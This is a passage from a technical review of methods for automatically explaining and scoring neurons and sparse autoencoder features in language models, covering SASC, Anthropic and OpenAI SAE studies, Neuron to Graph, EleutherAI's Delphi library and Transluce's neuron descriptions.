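Factor 195 is the most revealing. Yun and colleagues checked its 200 strongest activations in layer 10 and found lists of nouns in all of them, yet their label scored below zero. GPT-3 may have written phrases about nouns instead of lists of nouns. SASC's explanation is a list, so the texts GPT-3 wrote to fit it may well have been lists too. If so, the factor responded to the form of the texts, and the explanation scored very high even though it described their subject rather than their form.

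Similarly, the human label for the unit-conversion factor fits 95.5% of the factor's strongest activations in layer 10 but scores about zero. A low score can therefore mean that GPT-3 wrote unsuitable text, or that averaging hid a response to one or two tokens. Wording also matters. Two nearly identical explanations of factor 30 scored 4.44 and 0.90, though with ten texts on each side, some of that gap could be chance.

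Short n-grams limit SASC on factors 297 and 322, whose patterns don't fit in a trigram. Yun and colleagues' examples for factor 297 include a passage with the words "can't get you out of my head" twice, and those for factor 322 combine a birth date, a name, family and a career. SASC's explanations of both factors look wrong, but they outscore the human labels and count towards the 61%.

SASC's average score across all factors was 1.77, and scores fell in deeper layers. OpenAI saw the same decline in GPT-2 XL. In BERT, the method is probably part of the cause, because Yun and colleagues found that factors specific to deeper layers tend to capture sentence patterns and long-range structure.

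### Explanations of factors that a classifier uses

Singh and colleagues also checked whether the explanations help predict what a factor is useful for. They trained simple classifiers on the factors' activations for three tasks, took the 25 factors with the largest weights in each, and judged by hand whether each factor's explanation was relevant to the task. They judged 96% of the explanations relevant for sorting news headlines into four topics, 44% for telling positive from negative film reviews, and 35% for recognising emotions in tweets.

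The result for news is less impressive than it looks. In the one classifier whose factors the paper lists in full, ten of the 25 entries are factor 378 in different layers, and SASC explains nearly all ten as sports teams. One of the four topics is world news, so "geography" also counted as relevant. The paper does not report how many randomly chosen explanations would have counted as relevant. For emotions, SASC explained the factor with the largest weight as "types of road interchanges", so either the explanation is wrong or the classifier relied on an accidental pattern in the tweets.

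### Models of the brain

The third test used brain scans of three people who had each listened to about 20 hours of spoken stories. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen, a sign of neural activity, in small cubes of the brain called voxels. For each voxel, Singh and colleagues fitted a model to predict its response from a language model's representation of the words. They then applied SASC to 1,500 of these models. One voxel's top phrases included "sliced cucumber" and "sauteed shiitake", which GPT-3 summarised as "food preparation". The average score was 1.27.

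That score measures only how well an explanation suits the fitted model. To test the explanations on the brain itself, Singh and colleagues predicted each voxel's recorded response to new stories by measuring how close the words were in meaning to that voxel's explanation. The average rank correlation was 0.033, which is reliably above zero but tiny. One reason may be that a short phrase matches very little of what happens in three test stories.

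A later experiment, reported in *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* (Antonello, Singh and colleagues, 2024), gave stronger evidence. It used a similar procedure to explain 17 voxels in each of three people. A language model then wrote stories in which each paragraph fitted one voxel's explanation, and the researchers scanned the same people again. Of the 51 voxels, 41 responded more strongly to the paragraph written for them than to the others. The average increase was about 0.2 standard deviations, compared with an estimated maximum of 0.4 to 0.7 for most voxels. Many voxels also responded to paragraphs written for related explanations, such as directions and locations, so Antonello and colleagues treat the explanations as hypotheses about what raises a voxel's response, not as one-to-one labels.

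## The first explained sparse autoencoder features

Within months of SASC, researchers were using OpenAI's procedure, with few changes, to explain features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Cunningham and colleagues posted their results in September 2023, and Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic followed in October. Both groups studied very small target models and reported that SAE features were easier to explain than neurons.

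Researchers moved to larger target models in 2024. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model Anthropic released that March. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024), from OpenAI, studied GPT-2 small and GPT-4, and mostly tested word patterns instead of written explanations.

| Study | Target model | SAE trained on | Explainer model | Scoring |
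|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia-70M | Residual stream, feed-forward layers | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 simulates; correlation |
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer | Feed-forward layer | Claude 2 | Claude 2 predicts; rank correlation |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | Residual stream, middle layer | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3 Opus predicts, and rates specificity from 0 to 3 |
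| Gao and colleagues | GPT-2 small, GPT-4 | Residual stream, later layer | None (word patterns) | Precision and recall |

### SAE features against other directions

Cunningham and colleagues took a 64-token excerpt from each of 50,000 lines of web text and gave GPT-4 five of the 20 excerpts that activated a feature most strongly. GPT-3.5 then simulated the feature on five other top excerpts and five random ones, 640 tokens in all. Like Lee and colleagues, they could not get GPT-4's token probabilities.

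Pythia-70M has six layers and a residual stream 512 numbers wide, and the main SAEs had twice as many features. These are the first five features from layer 1, with the wording slightly shortened:

| Explanation | Simulation score |
|---|---|
| parts of individual names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| the letter "W" and words beginning with "w" | 0.55 |
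| the number "5", and more weakly personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| legal terms and court case references | 0.19 |

The highest-scoring explanation combines a digit with personal names, so a feature can score relatively well without having a single meaning.

Cunningham and colleagues compared 150 SAE features with 150 directions of each of four other kinds: individual coordinates of the residual stream, random directions, and directions found by two older statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds the directions along which activations vary most, and ICA finds directions whose activations are as independent of one another as possible.

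In the early layers, the SAE features scored far higher than all four. But by layer 4, ICA did about as well, and in the last layer the SAE features had almost no lead. SAEs may work less well there, or late features may be best explained by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 was not given. For example, one feature in the last layer is active inside parentheses and makes a closing parenthesis more likely. Scores also fell with depth for GPT-2 XL's neurons and BERT's transformer factors, so the decline is not specific to SAEs.

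Two controls support the result for the early layers. The first corrects for a difference in sparsity. A PCA direction is active on half of all possible inputs, whereas an SAE feature is active only above a threshold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore let only the $K$ strongest PCA or ICA directions be active on each token, with $K$ equal to the average number of active SAE features. This closed only a small part of the gap. The second control used only random test excerpts. All scores fell, as they had for OpenAI, but the SAE features still scored higher.

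SAEs with fewer features than the residual stream has dimensions scored about as well as larger ones. The SAE features' lead over the other directions therefore doesn't depend on having more features than dimensions, and it isn't in itself evidence of superposition.

None of these comparisons involves neurons. The coordinates of the residual stream are not neurons, and they scored no better than random directions. Cunningham and colleagues also did not score any explanations for Pythia-410M, a larger model that they used to test the effects of SAE features. Given a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives someone a snack, the model should predict "Bob". The researchers changed the model's activations to make it predict a different name, and they had to change fewer SAE features than PCA directions to get equally close to the intended output.

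### SAE features against neurons

Cunningham and colleagues compared SAE features with neurons in the feed-forward layers of Pythia-70M and described their success as mixed. Many SAE features scored higher than the neurons, but many others were never active. In an SAE with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half of the features might be active enough to explain.

The comparison by Bricken and colleagues is cleaner. Their target model had a single layer of 512 neurons, and they trained the SAE on those neurons' activations, so the neurons and the SAE features represent the same data. The main SAE had 4,096 features. They left out 168 that were never active in their sample and 292 that were active less than once in a million examples, about 11% in total.

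Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, rated 162 SAE features and neurons without knowing which were which. He saw examples from the full range of activation strengths, because a polysemantic neuron can look consistent if a rater sees only its strongest examples. The rating combined his confidence in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the active tokens and the feature's effect on the output. The median rating, out of a possible 14, was 12 for SAE features and 0 for neurons. A rating of 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis. The difference is very large, but it depends on a single rater who was also an author.

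Claude 2 repeated the comparison on a larger scale. For each SAE feature or neuron it received 49 short exemplars:

- ten with top activations
- 24 from twelve lower levels of activation
- five chosen at random
- ten with the tokens that usually activate the feature, but in different contexts.

Claude 2 also received the tokens that the feature makes most and least likely to come next. In a separate conversation, it used its explanation to predict the feature's activations on 60 new excerpts of nine tokens each. Twenty of these again showed the feature's usual tokens in other contexts. If a feature responds to "the" only in text about machine learning, the explanation "the word *the*" should fail on those twenty, although it might do well on OpenAI's mix of top and random excerpts.

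Claude 2 wrote its predictions as text, so the researchers did not need its token probabilities. They scored the predictions with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the values instead of their sizes. SAE features scored well above neurons on average. However, in a control with shuffled weights, SAE features had an even higher median score.

Bricken and colleagues also tested whether the explanations match the features' effects on the model's output. Claude 2 received an explanation and a list of tokens, and judged whether each token was likely to follow when the feature was active. Half the tokens were ones the feature makes more likely, and the rest were random. Claude 2 was right 74% of the time for SAE features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. SAE training doesn't use these effects on the output, so the result is independent support for the features.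 It is weaker evidence about explanations written from text alone, because Claude 2 had already seen the ten tokens whose probability each feature increased most. The test excluded those ten, but other tokens that a feature makes more likely are often similar to them.

Templeton and colleagues repeated the prediction test on Claude 3 Sonnet, with Claude 3 Opus as explainer and scorer. A random sample of 100 SAE features again scored significantly higher than 100 random neurons. They also checked whether the features merely duplicated neurons in earlier layers. For 82% of the SAE features they sampled, no neuron in an earlier layer had activations that correlated above 0.3 with the feature's.

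The SAE features came from the residual stream and the neurons from feed-forward layers, so some of the difference in scores may be due to their location in the model. Bricken and colleagues avoided this problem, but only in a one-layer model.

### How sparsity affects the comparison

Each of the three studies used the same models to explain and score both SAE features and neurons, so a better explainer model cannot explain the difference in scores. However, SAE features are active much less often than neurons, and sparsity alone can change a score.

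Half of the 60 test excerpts in Bricken and colleagues' study came from text that activates the feature, which is far more than ordinary text would contain. To correct for this, they also calculated scores with each token weighted by how common its kind is. Tokens from random excerpts have a weight of 1. For tokens from an excerpt at a given activation level, the weight is

$$w = (\text{share of tokens on which the feature is active}) \times (\text{share of those activations at that level})$$

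If a feature is active on one token in 10,000 and 5% of its activations fall at a certain level, a token from an excerpt at that level has a weight of 0.0001 × 0.05 = 0.000005. It would take 200,000 such tokens to count as much as one random token, so the score depends almost entirely on random text, where the feature is nearly always inactive.

With these weights, many SAE features scored close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less. Bricken and colleagues suggest this is because neurons are active on more of the random text, which gives the explanation something to predict. They preferred the unweighted scores because the weighted version heavily penalises an explanation for a few false alarms and can reward one that predicts almost no activity. The objection is reasonable, but the size of the SAE features' advantage still depends on the choice of test text. Cunningham and colleagues'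 SAE features kept their lead on random excerpts, though those excerpts had to contain some variation in the feature's activation.

The average scores also leave out what an SAE misses. A layer's neurons contain everything the layer computes, but its SAE features only approximate the layer's activations. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced Pythia-70M's residual stream in layer 2 with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 25 to 40. In the one-layer model, the main SAE preserved 79% of the feed-forward layer's contribution to prediction. If the missing part is also the hardest to explain, comparing features one at a time makes the SAE look better than it is.

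### Rating how specific a feature is

Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, although 65% of the features in the largest were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. To study individual features, they used a simpler test than predicting activations. Claude 3 Opus received a feature's description together with text that activated the feature, and rated how well the two matched. Templeton and colleagues used this scale, here slightly shortened:

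| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The description is irrelevant to the whole context |
| 1 | It is related to the context, but only vaguely or not near the active text |
| 2 | It is loosely related to the active text, or related to the context nearby |
| 3 | It cleanly identifies the active text |

"Scaling Monosemanticity" used Claude 3 Opus to rate how well a feature's description matched the text that activated it. It tested about 1,000 activations of each of four features chosen for their simple meanings: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Strong activations nearly always matched the description. Weaker ones matched less well. For example, the bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. In a separate test on random samples, SAE features were significantly more specific than neurons from the preceding layer.

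*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming a feature after its strongest activations, because most of the time that the "Golden Gate Bridge feature" is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had already argued that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most and that very weak ones may mean little. Their steering experiments support this for the bridge feature. When they held it at ten times its highest normal activation, Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. The name is still a poor guide to what a weak activation means.

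The test also cannot detect a description that is too broad, because every text that Claude 3 Opus rates already activates the feature. "Famous landmarks" would fit every mention of the bridge, and the test would not reveal that the feature does not activate on text about the Eiffel Tower. Specificity is close to what Huang and colleagues called recall for neurons, the share of activating text that an explanation fits. What Templeton and colleagues call sensitivity is precision, the share of fitting text that activates the feature. They did not measure sensitivity systematically because it is hard to generate unbiased text about a concept. As a basic check, they ran the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature had the highest average activation of all features each time.

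"Scaling Monosemanticity" also used explanations to check which concepts had their own feature. For a prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", Claude 3 Sonnet explained the five features most active on the last token, so the target model was also the explainer model. A person then judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. By this test, the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list them all. Some of the other boroughs may have had features whose explanations were too vague to count.

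### Neuron to Graph

Gao and colleagues were mainly concerned about overly broad explanations, such as "the word *stop*" for a feature active only at the end of phrases like "don't stop". They expected the problem to grow with SAE size, because larger SAEs have rarer and more specific features.

To catch this mistake, a simulator has to process a lot of text where "stop" appears but the feature is inactive, which was too expensive with GPT-4. Bricken and colleagues had estimated that simulating 100,000 features on one 4,096-token text would cost $12,500 to $25,000. At that rate, simulating the 16 million features of Gao and colleagues' largest SAE would cost $2 million to $4 million per text. EleutherAI later estimated that earlier methods would cost about $200,000 for 1.5 million GPT-2 features, even with the usual small test samples.

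Gao and colleagues therefore used an improved version of Neuron to Graph (N2G), which Foote, Nanda and colleagues had introduced in 2023 for neurons. N2G needs no explainer model. It describes a feature as a set of short token sequences, some with wildcards, and finds these sequences by running edited text through the target model.

Suppose a feature is active on the last word of "he said they never ever stop". N2G removes words from the beginning while the feature keeps at least half its original activation, perhaps leaving "never ever stop". It then replaces each remaining word in turn with a filler token. If replacing "never" stops the feature from activating but replacing "ever" does not, the pattern becomes "never * stop", where the asterisk stands for any token. N2G also adds a filler token at the beginning to check whether the feature depends on its position in the text. Another excerpt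 might produce the additional pattern "don't stop".

Gao and colleagues built the patterns from up to 16 randomly chosen activations of each feature and used another 16 to measure recall. If the patterns for "stop" match 12 of the 16 new activations, recall is 0.75. If they match 40 places in other text and the feature is active in 38, precision is 0.95. The single pattern "stop" would have a recall of 1, but if it matched 400 places and the feature was active in only 50, its precision would be 0.125. Checking a match takes a text search and the target model's activations, which requires far less compute than a simulation by GPT-4.

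The patterns' accuracy varied widely between features. For two features that Gao and colleagues show in full, one pattern has a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and the other has a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. Their reported N2G results are for GPT-2 small and compare kinds of SAE, but don't include neurons. Patterns for TopK SAEs had more than 1.5 times the recall of patterns for standard SAEs of the same size, and at least 0.9 times the precision. TopK sets many weak activations to zero, so part of the improvement may come from removing activations that a simple pattern would miss.

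Precision and recall treat a feature as either on or off, which makes a feature that is active almost everywhere trivially easy to explain. Gao and colleagues therefore also replaced the SAE's activations with values predicted by N2G, rebuilt the residual stream from them, and measured how well GPT-2 small then predicted text. This resembles OpenAI's ablation scoring, but for a whole layer at once. For a predicted value $s$ and a true activation $a$, they multiplied $s$ by

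$$c = \frac{\mathbb{E}[sa]}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}$$

which is the factor that makes the average of $(a - cs)^2$ as small as possible. The patterns accounted for more of GPT-2 small's performance than pairs of adjacent tokens did, and SAEs with more features and fewer of them active did best.

But N2G can only describe simple patterns. A feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages would need separate patterns for each language, and a feature for sarcasm might have no usable patterns. A low score can therefore mean the feature is too abstract for N2G, even if one sentence would describe it well. Gao and colleagues also found that many randomly chosen activations of their features, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning. They called for more expressive explanations that could still be tested for precision without much compute.

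## EleutherAI's open pipeline

In July 2024 EleutherAI released an open-source library that made explanations cheaper to score. Unlike Neuron to Graph, it kept them in ordinary language. Its first tests used SAE features from GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B. Paulo and colleagues followed with a longer study that October, and a revised version appeared at ICML in 2025. Their target models were Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct was usually both explainer and scorer.

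Paulo and colleagues treat an explanation as a classifier that should separate text that activates a feature from text that does not. An SAE feature is inactive on almost all text, so most of the variation in its activations comes from whether it is active at all. Guessing zero for the inactive tokens and the feature's average strength for the active ones would already predict its activations well.

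### Detection and fuzzing

In the main experiments, each feature had 200 test excerpts. The feature was active on 100 of them, ten from each decile of activation strength, and inactive on the other 100. Bricken and colleagues' test also used equal numbers of active and inactive excerpts.

For detection, the scorer reads the explanation and five shuffled excerpts, and answers 1 or 0 for each. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

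Fuzzing adds markers around some of the tokens, and the scorer judges whether every marked token fits the explanation. In EleutherAI's first version, the incorrect examples were excerpts that activated the feature but had markers around the wrong tokens. Llama 3 70B mostly failed to detect the misplaced markers. For their incorrect examples, Paulo and colleagues instead marked tokens in excerpts that did not activate the feature, which is an easier test.

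The two scores can differ sharply. One Gemma feature is mostly active on the word "is", and Llama's explanation described it as verbs that link a subject to additional information. This explanation scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because a marked "is" clearly fits it, but only 0.43 on detection, because almost any sentence contains a verb of that kind. The explanation for another feature, which is active on certain parts of web addresses, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. In fuzzing, the marked text is either a link or not a link, so the scorer can be right without identifying which part of a link activates the feature.

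Random text also rarely exposes an overly broad explanation, such as "the word *stop*" in Gao and colleagues' example. In 2024, EleutherAI tried a harder test, replacing the random excerpts with ones that strongly activated the ten most similar SAE features. Accuracy fell from over 80% to about chance. Similar features often activate on the same text, and EleutherAI did not remove those cases, so the explanations are probably somewhat better than this result suggests.

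### Surprisal and embedding

Surprisal scoring asks whether an explanation makes text easier to predict. The scorer is a base model, meaning one trained only to continue text. It computes the probability of an excerpt $x$ twice, once after the explanation $z$ and once after the neutral description $z_0$, "Various unrelated sentences". The difference is the explanation's information value for that excerpt:

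$$v(x) = \log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid z_0)$$

A good explanation should have a higher value on text that activates the feature. The score is the AUROC, the chance that a random activating excerpt has a higher value than a random non-activating one. Suppose the values are 6 and 1 for two activating excerpts, and 2 and −1 for two non-activating ones. The activating excerpt has the higher value in three of the four pairs, so the score is 0.75.

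Embedding scoring replaces the large scorer with a 400-million-parameter model that turns text into vectors. The explanation serves as a search query, and each excerpt gets a value based on how close its vector is to the query's. The score is again the AUROC. A 7-billion-parameter model did not significantly improve the results.

### Agreement with simulation and with people

Paulo and colleagues computed all these scores for 800 explanations of Gemma features. They also asked people to rate 81 explanations against about 700 excerpts in total, on a four-point scale. One end of the scale meant the explanation was unrelated to the text, and the other meant it described the active tokens. The table gives Spearman rank correlations.

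| Score | Correlation with simulation | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Simulation | – | 0.60 |

Fuzzing scores agreed with human ratings better than simulation scores did. The rating scale may favour fuzzing, though, because the top rating is for explanations that account for the active tokens, which is close to what fuzzing tests. Embedding and surprisal scores correlate at 0.79 and seem to depend more on a text's subject. A feature active on "plus" scored 0.73 on simulation but 0.43 on embedding, since sentences containing "plus" have no subject in common.

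Later work gives reasons to trust fuzzing less. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reworded explanations of SAE features without changing their meaning, then scored them again. The share of variation in scores that came from stable differences between features was 0.82 for detection and 0.24 for fuzzing on Pythia-160M, and 0.93 and 0.27 on Apertus-8B. A fuzzing score therefore depends heavily on how the explanation is worded. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) avoids this dependence by testing features without written explanations.

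In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found a flaw in the library's current code. In fuzzing, every non-activating excerpt has a marker at the same position. A rule that ignores the explanation and answers "no" whenever that position is marked is right about 98% of the time. Chen did not show that language models exploit this, and the flaw may not affect the 2024 results, which came from an older version. Still, the flaw means that a high fuzzing score from the current code is weak evidence by itself that an explanation is good.

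### Intervention scoring

The first four scores test how well an explanation predicts when a feature is active. Huang and colleagues had already found that explanations of when a neuron is active predict its effects poorly, so Paulo and colleagues added a fifth score, which tests explanations of a feature's effects. Llama 3.1 8B writes these explanations separately, from a different kind of evidence.

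For each feature, the researchers collect 40 prompts and cut each one off at the first token that activates the feature. They use ten of the prompts to generate the explanation. At the end of each of these ten, they raise the feature's activation and list the next tokens whose probability increases most. If the list contains "4", "10" and "40", the explainer model might answer "numbers".

The other 30 prompts are for scoring. The target model continues each prompt by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature's activation raised. The scorer, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, reads each continuation followed by the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of" and gives the probability that the explanation comes next. The score is

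$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{changed text})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\right]$$

If the explanation "numbers" has a probability of 0.002 after a normal continuation and 0.016 after a changed one, that prompt contributes ln 8, or about 2.1.

A strong enough change to a feature could make the model repeat one word forever, which would be trivial to explain. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjust the change for each feature until it shifts the model's next-token probabilities by a fixed amount, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Scores are comparable only when that amount is the same.

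In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, trained SAE features had clearly higher intervention scores than features of a random SAE, and higher than the same features with shuffled explanations. Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so some features have effects that are easy to describe even though the text that activates them looks unintelligible. One such feature makes the model write words about reputation, but its ordinary explanation had a detection score of only 0.6. Paulo and colleagues call these output features. To explain one, an explainer model that sees only activating text would have to guess what the target model was about to write.

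Intervention scores were low in early layers and rose with depth, probably because later layers are closer to the output. The method measures a feature's effect when researchers artificially strengthen it, which may differ from its effect at its usual strength.

### Choosing the exemplars

Cheap scores made it practical to test the prompt itself. The standard prompt contains 40 exemplars of 32 tokens, with markers around the active tokens and their activations listed after each exemplar. Paulo and colleagues changed one setting at a time on more than 500 features from a Gemma SAE with about 131,000 features. These are the median scores:

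| Setting | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest activations only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random sample of all activations | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each level of activation | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 10 exemplars | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 20 exemplars | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 40 exemplars | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 60 exemplars | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| No activation values | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
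| Chain of thought | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Random explanation | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

These choices matter little compared with the differences between features. With the standard prompt, the middle half of the features had fuzzing scores from 0.67 to 0.86. Chain of thought, in which the explainer model lists active words and shared patterns before it answers, took much more compute and did not help. EleutherAI had earlier found that it made Llama 3 70B focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer explanations. Moderate changes in exemplar length made no significant difference either, although Paulo and colleagues expect 32 tokens to be too few for features that respond to longer passages.

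The choice of exemplars can change a single feature's score much more than it changes the median. For one feature, the strongest exemplars were all about buffers, things that separate or protect, and the explanation scored 0.74 on detection. A random sample also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the broader explanation scored 0.93. For another feature, the explanation based on the strongest exemplars was about food and leftovers and scored 0.89. With a random sample, Llama missed the pattern and wrote an explanation about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54.

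Wider sampling scores better on average partly because of how the test was designed. The test excerpts came equally from all activation levels, and EleutherAI noted that exemplars chosen the same way should be expected to score better. The most strongly activating exemplars produced explanations that were better at rejecting inactive text, and these exemplars could still be the better choice for a researcher who cares mainly about strong activations.

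### Explainer models, people and neurons

Explanations from Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and humans had similar median fuzzing and detection scores, between 0.74 and 0.76. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.70 on both. Claude might have done better if Paulo and colleagues had adapted the prompt to it. On simulation, human explanations scored highest at 0.36, against 0.30 for Claude and 0.29 for Llama 3.1 70B. People explained only 100 features, but the result suggests that fuzzing and detection miss some differences in quality that simulation captures.

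In earlier studies, neurons were active far more often than SAE features. To address this problem in their own comparison, Paulo and colleagues counted only the 32 or 256 most active neurons on each token and treated all others as inactive.

| Features | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
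| Gemma 2 9B, top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 256 neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual-stream SAE | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, feed-forward SAE | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 256 neurons | 0.54 | 0.53 |

Making the neurons sparser raised their scores only slightly, so sparsity does not explain most of the gap between neurons and SAE features. Location doesn't either, because the feed-forward SAE for Llama 3.1 8B also scored far above the model's neurons. Explanations of those neurons scored barely better than random explanations. These results are stronger evidence for SAE features than the 2023 studies provided, and they come from much larger target models.

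In Gemma, the first few layers scored lowest and the rest were about equal, whereas scores had fallen with depth in GPT-2 XL, BERT and Pythia-70M.

### What the scores cost

In July 2024 EleutherAI estimated that explaining and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods. The estimate appears to assume very light scoring. EleutherAI's price list for Claude gives $3,400 per million features for explanations and $2,540 per million for scoring each feature on five excerpts, or about $8,900 in total for 1.5 million features.

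Paulo and colleagues later gave prices for a more thorough test with 100 excerpts per feature. These are the costs of scoring 100,000 features:

| Score | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 |

At these prices, detection alone would cost about $8,800 for 1.5 million features with Llama and $82,500 with Claude. Embedding scoring costs about $50 per 100,000 features.

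The saving over simulation also depends on the scorer. Simulation costs about five times as much as fuzzing when all tokens are simulated at once, but roughly 30 times as much without access to the scorer's token probabilities. Llama 3.1 70B and Claude gave the same explanations similar fuzzing and detection scores, while simulation scores were higher with Claude. A cheaper scorer is therefore good enough for fuzzing and detection, but probably not for simulation.

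### The library in 2025 and 2026

EleutherAI renamed the library Delphi and has continued to develop it. By April 2026, Delphi's documentation also covered transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. Users can now address the weakness of random contrasts by selecting inactive excerpts that resemble the active ones. Delphi gives the explainer model both kinds so that its explanation can leave out whatever they share. The default explainer is still Llama 3.1 70B, in a compressed form. In June 2026, SourcePulse's page tracking the code, *delphi by EleutherAI*, listed a change made four days earlier but no outside contributions in the previous month.

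Other researchers mostly use the library for detection. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) used it to generate several explanations for each feature and keep the highest-scoring one. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) used it to test labels for SAE features of Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. *DLM-Scope* (2026) applied a similar protocol to Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. According to Chen, Neuronpedia's server still runs a modified copy of the library's first version.

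Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *automating interpretability with agents 2*, checked Delphi's explanations of 50 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B by hand. Delphi used Claude Haiku 4.5 as both explainer model and scorer. They judged that 19 explanations failed. Seven were too narrow or too broad, seven described the input when the feature was about the output, three were unclear or too long, and two were wrong. Intervention scoring could catch errors like the seven on output features, but Delphi's documentation doesn't describe an intervention scorer.

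Parkhamchuk and Payne also had interpretability researchers explain 27 of the features, using experiments as well as exemplars. The researchers' explanations averaged 58% on detection, against 85% for Delphi's. For one feature, Delphi's explanation was just the phrase "so far", which scored 97.5%. The human explanation also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. If the longer explanation is correct, as Parkhamchuk and Payne believe, a careful scorer should have done about as well with it. In that case, Claude Haiku probably had trouble applying a qualified description, and a pipeline that keeps the highest-scoring explanation would discard the more accurate one.

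## Transluce's trained explainer

The central step in a system from the research lab Transluce is keeping the highest-scoring of several explanations. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, chose among 25 candidates, compared with five in the earlier SASC, and trained both the explainer model and the simulator for the task. On 23 October 2024 they released explanations of all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the chat version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

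### Two explanations per neuron

GPT-2's activation function never falls far below zero, so OpenAI lost little by setting negative activations to 0. In Llama's feed-forward layers, each neuron instead multiplies two numbers computed from the vector $z$ that enters the layer:

$$\phi_i(z) = \mathrm{SiLU}(u_i \cdot z)\,(v_i \cdot z)$$

The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost 0. The second factor can be positive or negative. If the first factor is 2 and the second is −1.5, the activation is −3, which affects later layers as strongly as +3 but in the opposite direction.

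Choi and colleagues collected exemplars for each neuron's most positive and most negative activations and explained the two directions separately, producing 917,504 explanations. The two directions are often related. For example, one neuron has its most negative activations in text about the Pacific Northwest and its most positive in text that mentions the east coast or the eastern Sierra.

The text came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations with chatbots, and from ten billion tokens of web pages. Excerpts are at most 95 tokens long, including a standard 30-token Llama chat opening, which leaves about 65 tokens of actual text. Choi and colleagues took only the beginning of each conversation, so a neuron that responds late in a long chat may have no suitable exemplars. They divided the text into three equal parts: one for exemplars, one for choosing between explanations and one for final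 tests.

### Writing the candidates

The explainer model receives 10 to 20 top exemplars, with braces around the most active tokens. This is close to the bracketed layout that Lee and colleagues had tested. To make the candidates differ, Choi and colleagues changed the selection of exemplars each time, along with the worked example at the start of the prompt. These are five candidates for the positive direction of a neuron in the last layer, with the wording shortened:

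| Candidate explanation | Simulation score |
|---|---|
| word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" | 0.86 |
| certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |

Four of the five attempts missed the pattern, so a system that asks for a single explanation would probably have missed it too.

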